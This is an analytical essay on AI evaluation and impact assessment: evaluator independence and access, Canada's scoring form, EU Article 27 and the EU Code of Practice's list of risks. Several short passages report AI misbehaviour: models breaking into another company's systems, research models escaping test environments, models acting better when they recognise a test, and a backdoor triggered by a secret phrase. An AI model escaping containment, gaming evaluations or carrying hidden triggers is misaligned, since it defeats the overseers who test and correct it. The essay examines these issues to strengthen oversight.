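An evaluator can refuse companies' money and still have close ties to them. This became a public issue in September 2026, after METR helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently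 joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

Critics also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity. An evaluator with friends at OpenAI might be too lenient with the company, but one who expects a catastrophe might be too harsh, or might look for signs of catastrophe and neglect to test for discrimination.

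METR has said that it takes no funding from the companies building the most advanced models. A spokesperson added that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Those answers address payment and the timing of one appointment, but not friendships or career prospects. Curi's article doesn't identify any case where these ties changed a finding. METR has also reported serious faults in Anthropic's monitoring, which is some evidence against the charge of leniency but can't show whether an evaluator with fewer ties would have reported more.

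AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. A commenter on the online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* made a similar point about finance, where regulators and Wall Street hire from each other because few people understand the markets. The commenter would rather see critics challenge particular decisions than infer misconduct from personal connections, but took more seriously the worry that evaluators may keep quiet for fear of losing access to the models.

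These ties can still do harm, even though the scarcity of experts explains why evaluators have them. Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would exclude organisations that AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. Evaluators could not accept payment that depends on their findings and would have full control over what they write. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and to let them publish their disagreements.

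Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, has serious gaps. According to the paper, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Its coverage of ties to family and friends is weak, and an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and offers him a much better-paid job while he is still evaluating it.

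Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A standard could bar evaluators from discussing jobs with the company during an evaluation and for a year afterwards, though that might drive away a few of the scarce experts. Evaluators' fear of not being invited back, which Bak-Coleman also raises, is harder to address. No rule about their conduct can remove that fear while the company decides whom to invite. Someone else would have to choose, such as the public broker that Thurnherr and colleagues propose.

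The alternatives to METR also have problems. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, criticised many evaluations for measuring only performance and not, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into software. The criticism is reasonable, but it comes from a company that sells evaluations. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. A rival would have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and copy what it saw.

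### What access do evaluators need?

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | *Black-box*: send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
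| AL2 | *Grey-box*: also see the probabilities behind the answers and some internal signals, and train the model further on chosen data | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | A large jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | *White-box*: examine and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

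The level of access affects what an evaluator can find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a yes-or-no question once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of never seeing that answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator could read the probability of that answer directly. Further training can also reveal abilities normally hidden by a model's refusals, which matters most if the developer will let users retrain the model.

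Information from the developer helps evaluators interpret what they find. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. The assurance was of some use, but METR had to take it on trust. With the internal reports, an evaluator could check whether the company had tested the model with its safeguards on. Such tests can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once an attacker had bypassed the safeguards.

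Evaluators also get little time. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed. A longer period may delay the release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets.

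More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. For example, someone may have trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. An evaluator who has the full training data but can only send the model prompts may never guess the phrase.

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator might leak trade secrets or details of a safeguard's weak points, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, or letting them work on site. They base this view largely on practice in other industries.

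Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them, making the test useless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement must therefore protect both sides. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations in cryptographically secure environments. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe this approach in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models.

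Academics and journalists often assess AI systems uninvited, which can be legally risky. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that researchers who collect data against a company's terms may face claims for breach of contract or copyright. Some commenters to the agency proposed a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects researchers from such claims. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop also wanted one, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

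Legal protection would not help outsiders study events inside a company, such as the incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting these incidents but points out that no outsider could have discovered, reproduced or verified them.

Even with complete access, an evaluator can produce a worthless result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that major companies have promised to let evaluators in. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the two.

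A hiring vendor that has tested only how often its tool agrees with recruiters can't yet claim that the tool finds the best applicants. An auditor couldn't determine whether it does even by examining every parameter in the model, because the missing evidence is in the employer's personnel records.

The connection is also weak if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with this problem. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would gain from the change, but the problem is real. Deeper access will solve it only if evaluators can reliably tell from a model's internal workings that it has recognised a test and changed its behaviour as a result.

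### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have committed to the accord. It is voluntary, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding". Under the accord, each company should put safety controls in place, have an internal team monitor its models, have outside auditors or evaluators check whether the controls work, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

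The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company can meet the December requirement for auditors by signing a contract.

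Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but criticises it for not specifying who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might check controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business. The omission is real, however, and the remedies Desai proposes, such as disclosing commercial relationships and stating what an audit left out, would also bind Schellman.

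Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that the companies know the most about AI. A White House official told Axios that the companies understand what the government's earlier voluntary framework requires and have "every right, reason and ability" to slow their models down if they are worried. Congress also seems unlikely to act soon, so the alternative to a voluntary audit may be no audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Shortly before the accord, Henry Papadatos, who heads the AI safety organisation SaferAI, said of such voluntary measures that goodwill was not enough.

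The first results are mixed. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and said this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but notes that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

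Desai argues that credible assurance needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people might attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to check controls and records.

Under the White House accord, the companies write the internal standards for their own controls. An auditor who checks a company only against those standards could truthfully report that it meets them, even if they are too weak to prevent harm. Public rules can also leave too much out. According to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), New York City's audit law for hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

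## How do assessment questionnaires turn disputed judgements into a result?

An organisation can fill in an impact assessment form without settling what counts as harm or how much each harm matters. The form's designers have either decided those questions already or left them to whoever completes it. Canada's federal government uses a form that produces a score, which determines the safeguards a department must adopt. The EU's AI Act requires a written description of the risks to people's rights but no score.

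### How Canada's form works

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for new automated decision systems. The rule covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions, which affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests and typically include decisions about visas and benefits. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or another official whom the head of the department names.

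In the official guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials recommend that a team with varied expertise answer the questions. The team completes the form at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, and the department publishes the final version. The guide's May 2026 edition gives the number of questions and the maximum points for each area:

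| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the team reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged groups among the clients |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed it, whether a non-automated fallback exists |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Trade secrecy, difficulty of explaining the output |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision, such as immigration or hiring |
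| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, who collected the data |
| **All risks** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted and what concerns they raised |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 | Bias tests, records of decisions, appeals, privacy |
| **All safeguards** | **41** | **77** | |

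The examples come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which contains the wording officials prepared for a revision that year.

The points for risks add up to the *raw impact score*, and the points for safeguards add up to the *mitigation score*. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the raw score is reduced by 15%. Otherwise, the raw score counts in full. The result, as a percentage of the 169 available points, puts the system in one of four levels.

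| Level | Score | Who makes the decision | Outside review | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide, and staff can override it | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate impact | 26–50% | The system may decide, and staff can override it | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high impact | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
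| IV, very high impact | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada last amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The duties in the table follow its November 2024 draft of changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The 2023 directive had the same rules as the draft on outside review and on who makes the final decision, but required no special approval at levels I and II. From level II, the draft also requires an analysis of how the system might affect different groups, and a personal explanation for anyone who is refused a benefit or service with the system's help. At level III, it requires recurring staff training in how the system works.

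Suppose a department uses the hiring tool to screen applicants for government jobs, and the department's answers earn 95 of the 169 risk points. The raw score is 56%, which puts the system at level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, or 80.5%, it gets the 15% deduction. This lowers the risk score to 80.75 points, or 48%, and the system drops to level II. With 61 points for safeguards, or 79%, the department gets no deduction and the system stays at level III.

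That one point decides whether the tool may reject applicants by itself or a person must make every final decision, and whether the deputy head must approve the system. The average safeguard question is worth almost two points, so the answer to a single question could change both outcomes.

The deduction changes a system's level only when the raw score is a little above a boundary. A system with a raw score of 65% would fall to 55% and remain at level III. Many systems never qualify for the deduction. One published form, from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers software that sorts employment insurance work. The department received 30 risk points and 29 safeguard points. It got no deduction, but the system was at level I anyway, with no outside review.

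### The judgements behind the score

The questions about data carry more points than the questions about impact. If a department gave the worst possible answer to every impact question and earned no risk points elsewhere, the system would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is level II, "moderate impact". A system that could do so much damage would almost certainly earn points in other areas too, but it would need about 35 more points to reach level III.

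One reason to give data a large share is that a leak of medical records can hurt people even if every decision is correct. Adding the areas together is more debatable, because a low score in one can then offset a high score in another. Someone who thinks that careful data handling can never make up for a serious violation of rights would prefer a rule under which a single "very high" answer puts the system in level IV.

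Some of the most important answers are disputed judgements. The team must rate the effect on people's rights as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high", and make similar choices about dignity, health and economic interests. An official may consider a rejected job application a moderate setback, but an applicant whom the tool has rejected for ten posts may disagree. Under the 2025 wording, the team is asked to explain each choice, which gives outsiders something to criticise, but the points come from the multiple-choice answers.

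The Secretariat tells teams to choose the option with the lowest score if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer. A team that knows little about a vendor's product could therefore get a lower risk score than a team that has investigated the same product and found problems. Completing the form again helps only if the team has learned more by then.

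The deduction also depends on the idea that safeguards can offset harm by the same proportion in every system. An appeals process might help a job applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected, if she learns about it and has time to use it. A log of software versions may help an investigator later, but it won't get the applicant the job. Both can count towards the same 15% deduction. A department that earned no points for consultation could still qualify, because it could collect 67 of the 77 points, or 87%.

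The result is also somewhat circular, because a department with enough safeguards to drop from level III to level II no longer has to keep a person in charge of final decisions, which is itself a safeguard. The best defence of the deduction is that it gives departments a reason to do more than the minimum, and that 15% is a modest reward. The 80% line would matter less if the deduction grew in proportion to the mitigation score, up to 15%. The departments with 61 and 62 points would then both end up at about 49.5%, in level II, but another department would end up just above the line between levels II and III.

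These problems are visible because the Canadian government publishes the maximum scores and rules. A critic can recalculate a result with different weights, which would be impossible if an official had just declared the system "moderate". The fixed rules also make it harder for a department to negotiate out of a duty. The officials in charge describe the form as a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), and they have changed the scoring more than once. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. A score of 30 would have been 24% of that total, close to the top of level I, but it is 18% of the present total. The questions have changed too, so a reader needs to check which version a department used before comparing percentages.

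### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. The law calls these organisations *deployers*, to distinguish them from the provider that develops or sells the system. The assessment must contain:

- a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
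- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- the kinds of people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific harms that those people may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The duty applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses the hiring tool would have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not, even though the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025) explain in *Governing AI Through Assessment* that the European Parliament had wanted to include all deployers.

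The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil-society organisations called the package "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply".

The Act also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, with an automated tool to make compliance easier. When Masai and colleagues wrote their chapter in 2025, the office had not published the template, and they knew of only two models designed for Article 27, one from the Catalan data protection authority and one from researchers at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Some legal scholars fear that an official questionnaire will turn the assessment into a box-ticking exercise.

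Without points, the council has to explain its reasoning in words. It might write that applicants with long career gaps could suffer because the tool scores them lower, so a recruiter will read every such application. A reader can then ask whether the recruiter has enough time. A reader can't question the reasoning in this way from a Canadian score of 48% alone, but might be able to from the published answers behind it.

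But the council still decides how serious the harm is, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must abandon the tool. Masai and colleagues quote one interpretation under which the risk "may remain high, albeit mitigated, if justified by the potential benefits". The council wants those benefits and judges whether they justify the risk, but the applicants bear most of the risk. Two councils could describe the same facts equally well and reach opposite conclusions.

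Masai and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to a conflict between two ways of thinking. A lawyer usually asks whether someone has violated a right, and the answer is yes or no. A risk analyst estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. If the hiring tool discriminates against one applicant in 500, the analyst may call the risk low, but the lawyer will say the council has still violated that applicant's right to equal treatment. Many proposed methods for Article 27 combine the two by placing each right on a grid of likelihood and severity. An assessor who uses such a grid still has to score how severe a violation of dignity is.

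The three researchers from the University of Trieste also compare the new duty with the history of technology assessment. They use three aspects that the philosopher Armin Grunwald identified in that tradition: *anticipation* of possible futures, *inclusion* of different people's knowledge and values, and *complexity*, which concerns choosing what is relevant.

Early technology assessors tried to predict consequences. Later ones accepted that much would remain uncertain, and began to compare possible futures and ask which ones people wanted. Masai and colleagues think Article 27 resembles the older approach because deployers look for harms from the system's intended use without discussing what a desirable outcome would be. On inclusion, the Parliament's 2023 text would have required deployers to involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible. The final law only encourages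 consultation. On complexity, experts decide what is relevant, and they take the system's purpose as given. The council has to consider how the tool might harm applicants, but not whether to automate the sifting of applications at all.

In 1972, the U.S. Congress told its assessors to compare a technology with other ways of reaching the same goal. Canada's form includes only a little of this comparison. In the 2025 wording, the team states whether it considered a process without automation and what would happen if the department did not use the system.

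Masai and colleagues add that a deployer assesses a finished product and can rarely redesign it, although the council could still raise the cut-off, keep a recruiter in charge or decide not to buy the tool. They criticise the text of the law, since nobody had yet carried out the assessment as a legal duty. Some councils may well consult applicants voluntarily.

### A classroom test of three forms

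Governments and companies often adopt impact assessment forms without publishing any evidence that they work. Johnson and Heidari tested three such forms in an experiment with 38 university students who had taken a machine learning course (*Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, 2023). In an 80-minute online class in March 2023, teams of three or four completed the Canadian form, one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or one from Microsoft. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users.

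Half of the teams assessed a realistic video chatbot that could play any character a user described. The other half assessed a version of it that interviewed job candidates. The researchers gave the students a questionnaire before and after the exercise to see whether their views had changed.

After completing the forms, half of the students changed which value, such as fairness or safety, they considered most urgent for their product. The students' average concern about such AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The average responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. The Canadian form produced the largest increase in responsibility and the smallest increase in concern. Johnson and Heidari suggest that the form's detailed questions about safeguards may explain why responsibility rose most.

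The numbers are weak evidence by themselves. The researchers ran no tests of statistical significance because the sample was so small. No group discussed the product without a form, so an hour of conversation about a lifelike chatbot might have made students more worried even without one.

The students' concerns differed depending on which form they used. Five students who used Microsoft's form named stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody who used the other forms did. Several who used the US form became concerned about children. Each form had a specific question on that subject. Some students also raised issues that nobody had listed at the start, such as job losses and the need for records that an auditor could check. A form can therefore direct people's attention to harms they would have missed, which gives its designers considerable influence over what an assessment finds.

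The students had many complaints about the forms:

- **Unclear questions.** Students found terms vague, and one pointed out that answers about safety and reliability could vary with who completed the form and when. Several who used the Canadian form didn't understand how their answers became a score.
- **Unsuitable answer formats.** Yes-or-no questions hid important details, while open questions left students unsure what the reviewers wanted.
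- **Missing information.** The teams had only a one-paragraph description of the chatbot and had to guess about its data and development. One student thought the form suited "more fleshed out products rather than just ideas".
- **Missing expertise.** Technical students struggled with the legal terms.
- **Poor fit with general-purpose AI.** The Canadian form requires a specific decision for the system to make or support, but the general chatbot had no single use. One student said that the problems would depend on the industry that adopted it.

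Some of these difficulties came from the experiment, since a real product manager would know more about the product than a student who had just read a paragraph. But the researchers deliberately gave the students about as much information as a team might have at the earliest stage, when a design is easiest to change. The problem with general-purpose AI is harder to attribute to the experiment, because the developer of such a model doesn't know everything that customers will do with it.

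A student who used the Canadian form also noticed that many of its questions covered only whether a procedure existed, so an organisation could write its own procedure and get credit for it. This supports the objection to the 15% deduction, since organisations may earn the points for paperwork as much as for protection.

Practitioners have tested other forms. Before the classroom study, ten European AI companies took part in a trial that examined whether users could tell how significant a risk was (*AI Impact Assessment*, 2021). In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners and AI Compliance Experts* (2024), Bogucka and colleagues developed a template with 20 practitioners and compliance experts and used it to assess an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. Another 13 people judged that the resulting report contained the information an assessment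 needs. This is useful evidence about clarity, but to find out whether the template identifies the right harms, researchers would have to follow the assistant in use and compare what went wrong with what the report had predicted.

By late 2023, Canada had added questions to its form about accessibility, which one student had found missing, and in 2025 it added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. These changes address several of the complaints, but it would take a new classroom test to show whether people now understand the score.

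### What the forms leave out

A good set of questions is only one part of an assessment. In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), Moss, Watkins and colleagues at the American research institute Data & Society studied impact assessments in fields such as environmental protection and human rights. They identified ten components that determine whether an assessment makes anyone accountable. The table shows how these components apply to the Canadian and European schemes.

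| Component | Canada | EU, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | A government directive | An EU law |
| Actors and forum: who answers to whom | Departments answer to the Treasury Board and the public | Deployers notify a market surveillance authority |
| Catalysing event | The start of design, and the launch | First use |
| Time frame | Regular reviews, at intervals the department chooses | Updates after relevant changes, with no fixed interval |
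| Public access | The department must publish the completed form | Article 27 doesn't require publication of the full assessment |
| Public consultation | Earns points, but isn't necessary for a result | Encouraged |
| Method | Fixed questions and points | Six required subjects, with the method left open |
| Assessors | The department, with outside experts from level II | The deployer |
| Impacts | Rights, dignity, health, economic interests, environment | Fundamental rights |
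| Harms and redress | Questions about appeals, and a duty to inform people of them | Plans for complaints and for dealing with harm |

The most serious omission in both schemes is that the organisation that wants to use the system also judges its effects, while the people affected have no guaranteed part in that judgement. Canada partly compensates with outside review and publication, so a rejected applicant could at least read what the department wrote about her. In the EU, an authority receives the results, but Article 27 does not require its approval before the system is used.

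Neither scheme guarantees that someone who suffers harm will get a remedy. An applicant may receive an explanation and a way to complain, but the complaint can fail because she can't prove what the tool did. Moss and colleagues distinguish *impacts*, the effects that an assessment records, from *harms*, which people experience. An assessor may measure every impact on the form and still miss the harm that matters most to an applicant.

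The other two forms in the classroom study left out more. When the students used it, the US form was optional and had no review process, and the answers stayed on the user's computer unless they exported them. Microsoft required its product teams to complete its form and have it reviewed internally. Outsiders could read the blank template, but it gave them no right to see a completed one.

The omissions also affect the debate over whether every organisation should use the same criteria. Standard criteria stop a department from skipping a subject because it is inconvenient. They also let outsiders compare similar systems and save small organisations from inventing a method. The classroom study provides some support for them, since students noticed more potential harms when a form mentioned them. Fixed criteria can also trigger duties automatically, as Canada's levels do, which is difficult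 with a free-form essay.

One objection to standard questionnaires is that AI systems and their settings differ too much for the same questions to suit them all. Some of the Microsoft form's questions did not apply to the students' product, and the Canadian form could not accommodate a chatbot with many uses. People may also treat a standard list as complete. If a form asks about children but not migrants, a busy team may overlook migrants. Fixed scoring also gives organisations a number to optimise for, especially when a few points separate one level from another.

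Fixed questions work best for facts that almost any assessor would need, such as who can override the system, what data it uses, whether anyone has tested it on disabled applicants and how people can appeal. Readers learn something even when a department leaves one of these questions blank. Fixed weights are harder to defend, because they make every department in the country use the same view of how harms compare.

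## How have political disputes changed what assessment tools cover?

An assessor can weigh two harms against each other only if the assessment tool lists both. Governments, companies and campaigners have argued over which harms to include, and several important texts have changed during those arguments. Comparing versions of a text shows what changed but not why, because a change that follows a complaint may have another cause.

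### The list of risks in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can do so. Companies that don't sign the Code must comply with the Act another way. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The list of compulsory risks became shorter as the Code went through three drafts and a final text.

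| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight, now including automated AI research; harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
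| March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| July 2025 (final) | The same four as in March | An example that companies must draw on when they look for further risks |

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) lists discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2024) still complained that the list neglected proven risks to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Companies also disagreed among themselves. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft, the model-hosting company Hugging Face warned that risks with stronger evidence would probably get too few resources.

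The November draft's persuasion category had also included misinformation, disinformation and loss of trust in the media. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published that December, replaced this with a narrower category of large-scale, harmful manipulation, such as election interference. The experts gave no reason for the narrowing in their note on the changes to the list.

The experts kept discrimination on the December list and gave an example close to the hiring tool, a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built with it. The developer of the general-purpose model behind the hiring tool would therefore have had to assess that risk. In March 2025, the experts moved discrimination to an optional list, along with privacy, the environment, and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. They also dropped the numerical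 targets they had proposed in December, which LexisNexis (2025) described as part of a shift towards giving companies more freedom in how they met the Code's aims.

The experts gave several reasons for the shorter list. The Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, and they read this as excluding risks that don't result from such capabilities. They also thought the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", as quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). *EU's general-purpose AI code*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports a related argument that developers can't know everything customers will do with a model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible when those products infringe rights.

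ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil society groups objected to all of this in a joint letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The experts had given a further reason in their published explainer, which was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The groups replied that all but one of the company frameworks that the explainer cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights. If that is right, a list modelled on those frameworks would repeat their omissions.

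The critics also argued that a risk can be systemic simply because so many people use a model. The experts' reading fits the wording of the Act better, because the definition lets wide reach make a risk's impact significant but still requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities. However, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that the Act's lead negotiators took the critics' side in a public letter.

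Whether discrimination depends on advanced capabilities is partly a factual question. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. Such a result would show that some bias can grow with a model's abilities, but not that bias is specific to the most advanced models, since less capable ones can discriminate too.

The claim that other laws cover these risks is easier to check, and CDT found several gaps. The EU's law on online services requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to rights. A private employer that uses the hiring tool doesn't need to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. The vendor must manage only those risks to rights that it can reasonably reduce through the design of its product or by giving users technical information.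 CDT concludes that this duty wouldn't cover bias in the underlying model. That may be an overstatement, because a vendor can test its tool's scores for bias and switch to another model. But it can't inspect or clean the training data of a model that another company owns.

Access to the data matters even more for sexual images of children. As Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out, outsiders found such images in LAION-5B, a large collection of training images, only because the collection was open to researchers. Most training data is not open, so often only the developer can check it. The argument for leaving risks to the companies that build products is therefore much weaker for these images than for hiring decisions.

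In the final text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts kept the four compulsory risks and required companies to do more to identify others. The March draft had listed the remaining risks for "potential consideration". Under the final Code, a company must list risks that could be systemic, using examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and sexual images of children. It then analyses them and decides which are systemic. If it decides that discrimination is systemic, it must test for it and set a limit on how much of that risk is acceptable.

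A company can also decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk, because a systemic risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The hiring tool's developer could take no further action after noting that older models also discriminate. The experts had not abandoned their narrow reading, since their statement accompanying the Code asked the Commission to make clear that it would apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

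Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw the March draft as a sign that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They report that a participant in a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. This suggests that competitiveness was part of the discussion, but an unnamed participant's remark isn't enough to establish why the experts changed the list. In their final statement, the experts mention feedback from companies, civil society and independent specialists, as well as "challenging legal constraints", but don't link any of these to a particular change.

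### When companies need outside evaluators

The rules on outside evaluation changed just as much. In November 2024, the experts wanted "sufficient independent expert testing" before a company deployed a model, but did not define "sufficient". They asked readers when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

Under conditions they set in December, a company would need outside assessors for a systemic risk if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own staff and explain why.

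The experts explained that some respondents had asked for stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers said that outside evaluation was still a young field, that the work could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might in effect become a system of official approval. The experts responded by specifying when a company needed outside evaluators and making clear that it could reject their recommendations.

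CDT welcomed the March draft for strengthening the requirement for outside assessments. *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, by the British law firm Slaughter and May, reported that some technology industry bodies still called the assessments "burdensome".

The final Code requires outside evaluation for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For example, if a company's previous model scored 70 on the relevant tests and its new one scores 69, the company doesn't need outside evaluators, provided it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no other reason to think it riskier. If the new model scores 85, the company probably does need them. The exception therefore suits minor updates and smaller models better than major releases. The earlier model doesn't need to have passed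 a full assessment if it was on the market before the Code appeared and there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

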